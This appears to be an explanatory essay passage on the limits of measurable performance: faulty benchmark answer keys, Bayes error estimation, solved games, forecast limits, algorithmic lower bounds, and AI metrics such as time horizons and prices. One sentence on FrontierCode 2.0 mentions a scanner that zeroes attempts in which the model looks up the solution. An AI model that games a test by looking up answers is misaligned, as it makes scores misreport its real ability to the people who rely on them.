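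Coding benchmarks replace the answer key with tests that run the model's program. Tests can reject a correct program, for example because it words an error message differently, and they can pass a wrong one that fails only in cases nobody thought to check. If tests reject a share r of correct programs and pass a share w of wrong ones, a model that is right with probability a scores

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

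If a is 80 percent, r is 5 percent and w is 10 percent, the score is 78 percent. That is close to 80 percent only because the two errors nearly cancel. A perfect programmer would score 95 percent on the same tests.

Such faults were common in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software problems. In 2024, OpenAI had developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems and discarded about 68 percent, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests might reject valid solutions. Faults also occur in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis adopted a repaired grader for a simulated banking benchmark. The old grader had misjudged some attempts in which the agent ran into trouble and then recovered. This and other grading fixes raised scores slightly and left most rankings unchanged.

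Newer coding benchmarks are designed to prevent both kinds of error. FrontierCode 2.0 uses hidden tests and a list of criteria that each project's maintainers helped write to assess whether a maintainer would accept the change. Its tasks are private, and an attempt scores zero if a scanner detects the model looking up the solution.

### Estimating the Bayes error

Once the answer key's errors are corrected, the remaining limit is the Bayes error. Nobody can observe it directly, because real inputs rarely repeat 1,000 times the way the bank's forms did.

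One way to estimate the lowest possible error is to ask many people to label each item and measure how often they disagree. If 80 percent of annotators call a blurry photograph a cat, the best single answer matches a random annotator 80 percent of the time, so the estimated error for that item is 20 percent. With few annotators, the estimate is too low on average. If opinion on an item is evenly split and three people label it, they will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the estimated error averages 25 percent when the true figure is 50.

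Careless annotators inflate estimates of the Bayes error that are based on disagreement between labels. In Northcutt and colleagues' expert review, the reviewers at first disagreed on 23 percent of the images, then settled all of them by discussion. Most of the disagreement came from haste or unfamiliarity, so 23 percent would have been too high an estimate. Repeated labels also don't reveal errors that annotators share. If nearly everyone mistakes one species of beetle for another, the labels will agree and the estimate will be close to zero.

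A second method needs only one label per item. Thomas Cover, who later had people bet on the next letter of English text, proved with Peter Hart in 1967 that a very simple classifier reveals the Bayes error to within a factor of two. The classifier finds the most similar item in a labeled collection and copies its label. With enough data, the two items are practically identical, like two of the bank's forms. If each is A with probability 90 percent, their labels differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. In general, for two classes,

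Bayes error ≤ R ≤ 2 × Bayes error × (1 − Bayes error),

where R is the error rate of the copying classifier. A measured R of 18 percent means that the Bayes error is between 10 and 18 percent.

The proof assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the photograph whose pixels most closely match a given one may show something else. R is then too high, and so is the lower bound calculated from it. Researchers can instead measure similarity with a neural network's internal features, which brings related pictures closer together. But if the features leave out a detail that matters, the method treats the resulting errors as uncertainty in the world.

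The third method uses soft labels, which are probabilities instead of single answers. A radiologist might put the chance that a shadow is a tumor at 70 percent. Averaging min(η, 1 − η) over the scans, where η is the probability given for each scan, gives the Bayes error without training a classifier. For four scans rated 95, 90, 70 and 50 percent, the error is (5 + 10 + 30 + 50)/4, or about 24 percent.

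This works only if the probabilities are accurate. If a radiologist reports 99 percent when the true chance is 90, the estimated error is 1 percent instead of 10. Random mistakes lower the estimate even when they average out. If the true chance is 50 percent and two radiologists report 40 and 60, each report gives an estimated error of 40 percent instead of 50.

A good classifier can be used to check all three methods. If a model that wasn't trained on the test data makes errors on 4 percent of a large sample, the Bayes error for that kind of data can't be much above 4 percent, even if one of the methods gives a higher estimate.

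### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Some questions have no single right answer. People differ over whether a joke is offensive or which of two summaries is better, and labeling more carefully won't make them agree. Treating the majority vote as the right answer makes a difference of opinion look like label noise.

The best possible score depends on what the test asks a model to predict. Suppose 60 percent of people find a certain comment offensive. A model can predict the majority view perfectly, but it can match a randomly chosen person only 60 percent of the time. Information about who is answering may raise that limit. If 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group find a comment offensive, the best guess about an unknown person is right 55 percent of the time. A model given the person's group can be right 85 percent of the time.

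For the same reason, the rate at which annotators agree isn't a ceiling for models, although people often treat it as one. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer and each annotator finds it 90 percent of the time, independently. Two annotators agree 82 percent of the time, but a model that is always right agrees with each of them 90 percent of the time. A majority vote of five such annotators is right 99 percent of the time, so unreliable annotators can still produce a good answer key, although voting doesn't remove mistakes they share.

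When several answers are right, a test can accept any of them, as the newer ImageNet labels do. When people genuinely disagree, the model can instead predict what share of them would give each answer, and the prediction can be scored with cross-entropy. The lowest possible score is then the entropy of people's answers, and a model that reaches it predicts those answers as well as the question allows. Other tests replace percentage scores with people's choices about which of two answers they prefer.

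### Telling a faulty key from a weak model

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how easily errors in an answer key can be mistaken for a limit on models. When it was new, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI later counted 57 percent of the problems as solved at least once, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. It allowed for errors in 10 percent and concluded that about 20 percent were probably too hard for the models of the time.

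In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of the flags were valid, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent. If a third of the answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67 percent on the old version. The models' supposed limit was therefore close to the highest score the answer key allowed, though some of the unsolved problems may also have been too hard. The first reviewers probably missed so many errors because a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and checking someone else's solution is much quicker than working one out.

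Comparing models on the same questions is a quick way to check whether errors in the answer key explain a model's lost points. On HLE-Diamond's knowledge questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Unless Claude was matching wrong answers in the key, at least 8 points of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall from a perfect score came from its own mistakes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar case with easy questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The 544 prompts come in families of four. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of single attempts correctly, but passed a stricter test of consistency on 80.5 to 92.4 percent of families. Since the best model passed on 92.4 percent, wrong answer keys can explain at most 7.6 points of any model's shortfall. The model at 80.5 percent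 therefore lost at least 11.9 points through its own mistakes.

Repeated attempts at one question can also help show whether the model or the answer key is wrong. If a model gives the official answer to an open-ended question in three attempts out of ten, that answer is reachable, and the other seven attempts are the model's errors. If several unrelated models keep giving the same "wrong" answer, the key is the first thing to suspect. This evidence isn't conclusive, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so a person still has to work the problem.

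The most reliable test is to audit a random sample of the model's answers, including those marked correct. Suppose a model has stalled at 94 percent. Experts check 100 of its misses and find that the model was right and the key wrong in 60, which suggests that errors in the key account for about 3.6 of the 6 missing points. With a sample of 100, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.2. They also check 100 answers marked correct and find two that are wrong but match an error in the key, which subtracts about 1.9 points. The model's real accuracy is then about 95.7 percent. Auditing only the misses would have given 97.6 percent, because it can raise a score but never lower it.

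## Games, forecasts and algorithms with a best possible result

Some tasks have a best possible result, however capable the solver is. No checkers player can do better than draw against a perfect opponent, and nobody can guarantee to sort five items in fewer than seven comparisons. Both limits have been proved. Others, such as the two-week limit on weather forecasts, are estimates, and several supposed limits on algorithms turned out to be wrong in 2026.

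### What it means to solve a game

In a game without chance or hidden information, every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. The rules determine the result of each final position, and working backward from these gives the result of every other position. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position. It is a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one, and otherwise it is a draw.

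Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to label one by one. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) reported that dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The team labeled all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until play reached one of those positions.

The forward search could skip most lines of play. To prove that Black can at least draw, a program must check every White move but needs to find only one good Black reply to each. Suppose each player makes five moves, with eight choices every time. That allows about a billion sequences, but the proof for Black covers only 8⁵, or 32,768, of them. Together with a similar proof for White, this shows that neither side can force a win.

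The mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out in *Checkers is a draw* (2007) that the result applies to the starting position. The team had not computed perfect play from every position that could arise through careless play. According to the University of Alberta (2007), it had solved only 19 of the three-move openings because those were enough for the proof.

According to Science News, Schaeffer's program Chinook had won the world championship in 1994, using rules of thumb to choose its moves. It was therefore stronger than any person 13 years before anyone knew the best possible result. The proof limits only what a player can achieve against perfect play. A perfect player can still beat weaker opponents, and some drawing moves give them more chances to make a mistake than others.

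### Draws between chess engines

Nobody has solved chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, but it is probably a draw too. When top programs play each other from balanced openings, nearly all games end in draws. Tournament organizers therefore choose openings that favor one side and have each program play both colors.

Frequent draws are good evidence of a ceiling but not proof, because two programs with similar methods could miss the same win. Checkers masters believed for 97 years that White always won from a certain position, and the program Chinook disproved this in less than a second, according to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*.

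Near a ceiling, a program's apparent improvement depends on its opponents. Chess ratings use the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a point. Suppose a new program draws 98 of 100 games against its predecessor and wins the other two. Its score is 51 percent, which implies a lead of only 7 rating points. Now suppose the old program scored 90 percent against a weaker player and the new one scores 95. The lead over that player rises from 382 points to 512, a gain of 130. The weaker player makes mistakes that the new program has learned to exploit, while its predecessor makes almost none that cost a game.

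### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasts fail because small errors grow. In the early 1960s, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that rounding the starting numbers in a simple weather model eventually produced completely different weather. If errors double every two days, an error of 1 percent of the maximum takes about 13 days (2 × log₂(100)) to ruin the forecast. Halving the starting error adds two days. By this reasoning, forecasts have no fixed time limit, because better measurements can always extend them.

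Lorenz argued in 1969 that a fixed limit could exist because errors in small features, such as gusts, grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features half the size of a large weather system to the whole system. In fully developed turbulence, each halving of size shortens the time to 63 percent of what it was. Even an error that starts out infinitely small then ruins the forecast after

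5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days.

The five-day figure is only an illustration, and large weather systems don't follow the law for turbulence exactly. The two-week limit is therefore much less certain than Carnot's.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network for forecasting, which was trained on past weather. They ran forecasts for 2020 and compared them with the weather that followed. Software calculated how each starting value affected the error days later, and they repeatedly adjusted the values to reduce that error. This cut the average error at 10 days by 86 percent. The forecasts stayed skillful (better than predicting typical weather for the season) for more than 30 days.

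Nobody could forecast this way in practice, because the adjustments use weather that hasn't happened yet. The experiment shows that a good starting point exists for the model, but not that anyone could measure it. The adjustments may also have canceled some of GraphCast's own errors. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting values to another neural network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. The largest reduction in its error was 21 percent, about four days into the forecast, so the adjustments were partly real corrections and partly specific to GraphCast.

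A more serious objection is that these models may not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors that causes the limit. The meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that very small errors grow much too slowly in Pangu-Weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether this is a flaw or an advantage. If GraphCast behaves the same way, we can learn little from its 30-day forecasts about how quickly small errors grow in the real atmosphere. Skillful daily forecasts well beyond two weeks, made in advance from real measurements, would be much stronger evidence against the limit.

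The limit applies to forecasts of the weather on a particular day. Like the Bayes error, it depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. Forecasts of seasonal averages, for example, can be useful months ahead.

### The fewest comparisons needed to sort a list

A list of n different items can be in n! orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. Each comparison of two items has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A method that always works therefore needs

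k ≥ log₂(n!).

Five items have 120 possible orders. Six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 of them, so sorting five items takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case. The following method never needs more than seven.

1. Compare A with B and C with D, then compare the larger items of the two pairs. Suppose the results are A < B, C < D and B < D. Three comparisons have put A, B and D in order.
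2. Compare E with B, then with A or D, to find its place among those three. That makes five.
3. C is known to be smaller than D, so it has to fit among at most three items. Comparing it with the middle one and then with one neighbor takes two more.

The bound isn't always achievable. For 12 items, it is 29 comparisons, but the true minimum is 30. For a million items, the bound is about 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method that repeatedly combines sorted lists, needs at most 18.95 million. This is within 2.5 percent of the bound, about as close as the best silicon solar cells are to their limit.

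This limit can also be avoided, because it applies only to methods that compare items. To sort a million letters by five-digit postal code, a clerk can deal them into ten piles by the last digit, stack the piles in order, and repeat for each remaining digit from right to left. That takes five million placements and no comparisons between letters.

### Matrix multiplication

Until November 2026, the best method for multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, was far from the proven minimum. The obvious way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. The result has n² entries, so the number of steps can't grow more slowly than n². The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. For decades, mathematicians knew only that ω lay between 2 and a slowly falling upper bound.

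In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method extends to larger matrices by dividing each into four blocks, treating the blocks like single numbers, and then dividing them again. Each doubling of size multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work for n × n matrices grows as n raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch traces the later improvements.

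| Date | Found by | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

The two results from 2026 used AI differently. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) used machine learning to tune the existing method. OpenAI's models found a new approach, based on multiplying polynomials, that lowered the exponent by about 700 times as much as the tuning did.

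Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021). On November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 2.25. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a faster method would make it possible to shrink certain computing networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than another theorem allows.

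Knowing the exponent doesn't reveal the best method for a matrix of ordinary size. OpenAI's proof also implies that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,024, the figures are:

| Method or limit | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 1,074 million |
| Strassen's method | 282 million |
| Proven minimum | 3 million |

The true minimum at this size could be anywhere between the last two. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October proof doesn't narrow that range, because it shows that methods approaching 2.25 exist but doesn't give one that is competitive at any particular size. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since described an explicit algorithm, but Maier expects no change in practical computing.

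The lower bound also assumes that a method adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides whole numbers without using their individual digits. A computer can work on individual bits, and Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that nobody has proved the bound for circuits that do so.

### Supposed limits that turned out to be wrong

Without a proof, people judge a limit by how long it has gone unbeaten and how natural it looks. Gasarch thought 2.25 was "pretty" enough to be optimal, and he was right. The same reasoning failed for multiplying two n-digit binary numbers. In 1971, Strassen and Arnold Schönhage conjectured that this could be done in about n log n steps, and two mathematicians proved it in 2019. The formula looked like a natural limit, but in 2026 OpenAI found a method whose number of steps grows slightly more slowly. Even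 after further improvements, the new method saves only about 0.02 percent of the steps for numbers a billion bits long. That figure ignores constant factors, which probably make the new method slower.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was more important because many other results depended on it. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis stated that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains how OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. Proofs that other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true no longer show anything about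 their difficulty.

The new algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Practical software for such problems uses other methods, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat them.

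### P versus NP

The most famous supposed limit on computation is that some problems in the class NP are not in the class P. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, and NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most experts believe this limit exists, but the question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

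In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every possible set of 300 users. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

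In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P ≠ NP conjecture. They showed that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries. The determinant is easy to compute, although it has the same products with minus signs on some of them. The result doesn't settle P versus NP, because such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

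Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, put the chance that P ≠ NP at 97 percent before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, 95 percent afterward and 96 percent after the algebraic result, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In a blog post of November 25, 2026, he said he expected a proof soon, but Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime.

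Even if P ≠ NP were proved, we would learn little about most problems that people need to solve. The proof would mean that every method is slow on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare. If a program takes a century on one input in a million and one second on each of the others, its worst case is a century, but most users would never notice. Fortnow writes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now rarely come across an unsolvable case unless they look for one.

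An approximate answer is also often good enough. Finding the shortest route through many cities is as hard as the Facebook problem, but if a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a fast method known since 1976 always finds a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest.

### A ceiling on one task and a ceiling on many

Chinook played checkers about as well as anything can, but it couldn't play chess. A ceiling on one task doesn't limit how many other tasks a system can learn. A delivery company whose routes are within 1 percent of the shortest possible has little to gain from a better route planner, but it could gain a great deal from a system that also handles customs forms and repairs.

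The same difference exists in mathematics. A correct proof can't become more correct, but there are always more theorems to prove. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October 2026, less than 10 percent of those it had given its models. That left at least 3,300 problems for better models to solve.

The range of problems that computers can solve has a proven limit. In 1936, the English mathematician Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if the prediction is "stops." Either prediction would be wrong, so no such predictor can exist.

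Turing's theorem applies to computers of any speed, but it rules out only a predictor that works in every case. A predictor can still answer correctly for a great many programs and reply "don't know" for the rest, and the theorem sets no maximum on how many it can get right.

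## Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

The induction motors that the German company AEG began producing in 1891 were about 80 percent efficient, so their efficiency could rise by at most a quarter, to 100 percent. But over roughly the next century, the weight of such a motor fell from 86 kilograms per kilowatt to 4.8, an 18-fold improvement, according to de Souza and colleagues.

Efficiency can't exceed 100 percent, so its growth must eventually slow. If a motor started at 80 percent and its efficiency grew by 2 percent a year, it would pass 100 percent in the twelfth year. Cost per watt and power per kilogram are open-ended metrics. They compare different kinds of quantities, so conservation of energy gives them no built-in limit.

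Other limits can still constrain a measure that has no ceiling, such as a motor's power per unit volume. In an idealized motor, doubling the magnetic field cuts the volume needed for a given power to a quarter. But steel saturates at around 2 tesla, and beyond that, more current in the windings adds little to the field. A smaller motor also has less surface through which to lose heat.

### Lighter motors and cheaper solar panels

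In 1898, one standard size of motor frame held a 5.5-kilowatt motor. By 1974, the same frame held a 75-kilowatt motor, almost 14 times as powerful. Better steel, insulation and cooling made this possible, but makers also let the motors run hotter. The rated temperature rose from 40 to 80 °C, although the method of measuring it also changed.

Smaller motors were also cheaper. In 1890, a 3.7-kilowatt motor weighed about 450 kilograms and cost about $900. In 1957, one weighed about 50 kilograms and cost $110, even before allowing for inflation. The price per kilogram hardly changed, so nearly all of the saving came from using less material.

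After 2000 the trend reversed. By 2020 small motors weighed 10.2 kilograms per kilowatt, because makers had added copper and steel to meet efficiency standards. (The abstract of de Souza and colleagues' paper gives 8.6, but 10.2 matches the 112.5 percent increase in its conclusions.) The averages come from only 12 motors in 2000 and 16 in 2020, but the change is too large to be due to sampling error.

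The reversal happened because makers gave up some progress on weight to improve efficiency, not because of a physical limit. This tradeoff applied to only one type of motor. Permanent-magnet synchronous motors of the same power and speed can weigh about 4 kilograms per kilowatt and have an efficiency above 93 percent.

Solar panels show an even larger difference between the two kinds of measure. The record efficiency for silicon cells rose from 25.0 to 27.4 percent between 1999 and 2024, which by itself would cut the cost of a watt by 9 percent. Panel prices fell from about $4 to 10 cents a watt at Chinese factories. Ordinary panels improved more than record cells, from about 13 to about 22 percent efficiency, but that explains less than a halving of the price. Most of the remaining drop came from cheaper silicon, thinner wafers and larger, more automated factories.

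Solar panels could keep getting cheaper, but it would matter less and less. A large solar farm cost about 70 cents a watt to build in 2024. Free panels would have cut that by only about a seventh, because the rest went to land, labor, frames and electrical equipment. The same arithmetic applies to speed, where computer engineers call it Amdahl's law. If half the time a job takes can't be reduced, speeding up the rest can at most double the speed of the whole job.

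### Percentages, errors and odds

Changing the scale can turn a bounded measure into an unbounded one. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), the number of successes for each failure.

| Success rate | Error rate | Odds of success | Steps in a row with an even chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 693 |

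When a success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, it gains 9 points and then 0.9, so a chart of percentages flattens. The error rate falls tenfold at each step and the odds of success rise about tenfold, so a chart of either on a logarithmic scale is nearly straight.

Which scale is more informative depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose a company handles 10,000 orders a day and each mistake costs $10 to fix. Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 percent saves $9,000 a day, and raising it to 99.9 percent saves another $900, so the flattening percentage is the right guide. But suppose every order passes through 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. Almost no orders succeed at 90 percent accuracy per step, 37 percent succeed at 99 percent, and 90 percent succeed at 99.9 percent. The second improvement is then worth more than the first, although it looks much smaller on a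 chart of per-step accuracy.

Error rates and odds are misleading when the true ceiling is below 100 percent. Suppose 2 percent of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, and a model's real error rate falls from 2 to 0.2 percent. The measured error rate falls only from about 4 to 2.2 percent, so a tenfold improvement looks less than twofold. Subtracting the faulty questions helps only if their share is known precisely. An analyst who estimated it at 1.9 percent would calculate the improved model's real error rate as 0.3 percent, while an estimate of 2.1 percent would give 0.1 percent.

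Small samples cause a similar problem. A model that makes one mistake in 500 questions has half the error rate of a model that makes two, but the difference could easily be luck.

### Heaters, heat pumps and the choice of denominator

An electric heater is 100 percent efficient because it turns all of its electricity into heat. A heat pump still delivers about three times as much heat from the same electricity, because it also draws heat from outdoors.

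*On the Efficiency of US Electricity Usage since 1900* (Ayres, Ayres and Pokrovsky, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of efficiency. First-law efficiency is useful output divided by input. Second-law efficiency is the least energy that any method would need for a task, divided by the energy actually used. For example, to keep a room at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, an ideal heat pump could deliver 293/15, or about 20, units of heat per unit of electricity, according to Carnot's formula. Both efficiencies are lower when measured from the fuel burned at a power station that turns 30 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity.

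| Device | Heat per unit of electricity | Second-law efficiency, counting from the electricity | Second-law efficiency, counting from the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric heater | 1 | 5% | 1.5% |
| Typical heat pump | 3 | 15% | 4.5% |
| Ideal heat pump | 20 | 100% | 30% |

The heater is at its ceiling by one measure and far below it by the other. Second-law efficiency is the better guide to what a different device might achieve, but it overstates what is practical. A real heat pump has to produce heat well above room temperature, because otherwise its heat exchanger would be too large to install. Ayres and colleagues put the practical maximum at around 4 units of heat, not 20. Neither measure accounts for insulation, which reduces the heat the house needs.

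Averages over many uses can also hide progress. Ayres and colleagues found that every use of electricity in the United States became more efficient between 1900 and 1998, but overall second-law efficiency stayed almost constant because low-temperature heating, the least efficient use, took a growing share.

Average efficiency can barely rise even when every use of electricity becomes much more efficient, if a larger share of the electricity goes to the least efficient use. Suppose motors take 80 percent of the electricity at 60 percent efficiency, and heating takes 20 percent at 2 percent efficiency. The average is about 48 percent. Later, motors reach 80 percent efficiency and heating 5 percent, but people keep their homes warmer and heating now takes 40 percent of the electricity. The average is then only 50 percent. Similarly, an AI system's overall success rate can stay flat while it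 gets better at every kind of task, if its users respond by giving it harder ones.

### AI measures with a ceiling

Benchmark accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, and errors in the answer key often lower the score a model can get by answering correctly. As scores rise, they also become less useful for telling models apart. In tests of tax work, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, models scored from 60 to 90 percent, and as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on a test, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Such close scores are weak evidence of a ceiling, because competing models often have similar training and weaknesses.

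Some bounded measures have their limit at chance rather than at a perfect score. American adults could recognize images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but for models released since 2025 the figure is 54 percent (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Guessing would give 50 percent, so this measure can't fall much further. Even so, image generators could still get much better at drawing what the user asked for.

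The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Way of stating the result | October 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
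|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2.5% | 41.3% | 17 times higher |
| Failure rate | 97.5% | 58.7% | 40% lower |
| Odds of success | 1 to 39 | 1 to 1.4 | 27 times higher |

All three rows describe the same results, so someone could pick whichever row would best impress or reassure an audience. The plain success rate is probably the most useful here because it is the share of projects a client could hand over to the agents. It can rise by a factor of only 2.4 from its current level, so its growth has to slow even if the agents improve as quickly as before.

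A score of 100 percent on the index would mean that agents match the freelancers on these projects, but wouldn't rule out further improvement. The index gives no extra credit for work that is better than the professional's or costs a hundredth as much. Freelance projects also tend to be self-contained, unlike most of what an employee does.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed an alternative with no ceiling. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR times people on a range of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

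A horizon can keep growing when a success rate can't, for the reason shown in the last column of the odds table. If a model makes mistakes at a steady rate, cutting that rate tenfold lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. The horizon could even become infinite for a model with limited ability, if its success rate never dropped below half however long the task.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth has been faster since. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the tasks were too short. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant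 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

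Changing the tasks matters more. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the implied growth from tenfold to 17-fold a year.

Doublings of an AI time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

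Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. A model with a two-hour horizon on software would have had a horizon of one to three minutes on screen-based tasks. Horizons for both kinds of work were growing about equally fast, but the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was growing more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

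Most of METR's earlier tasks came with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from METR's data with success rates on work inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the projections infer horizons from models' general ratings instead of measuring them. But OpenAI's own figures are much lower than METR's. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

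### Prices and ratings

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The paper tracks the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price of scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice science exam fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

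How fast prices fall depends on the test and on how recently the score was first reached. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

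Prices for old abilities can fall while prices for new ones rise. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices for old abilities may be due to a subsidy.

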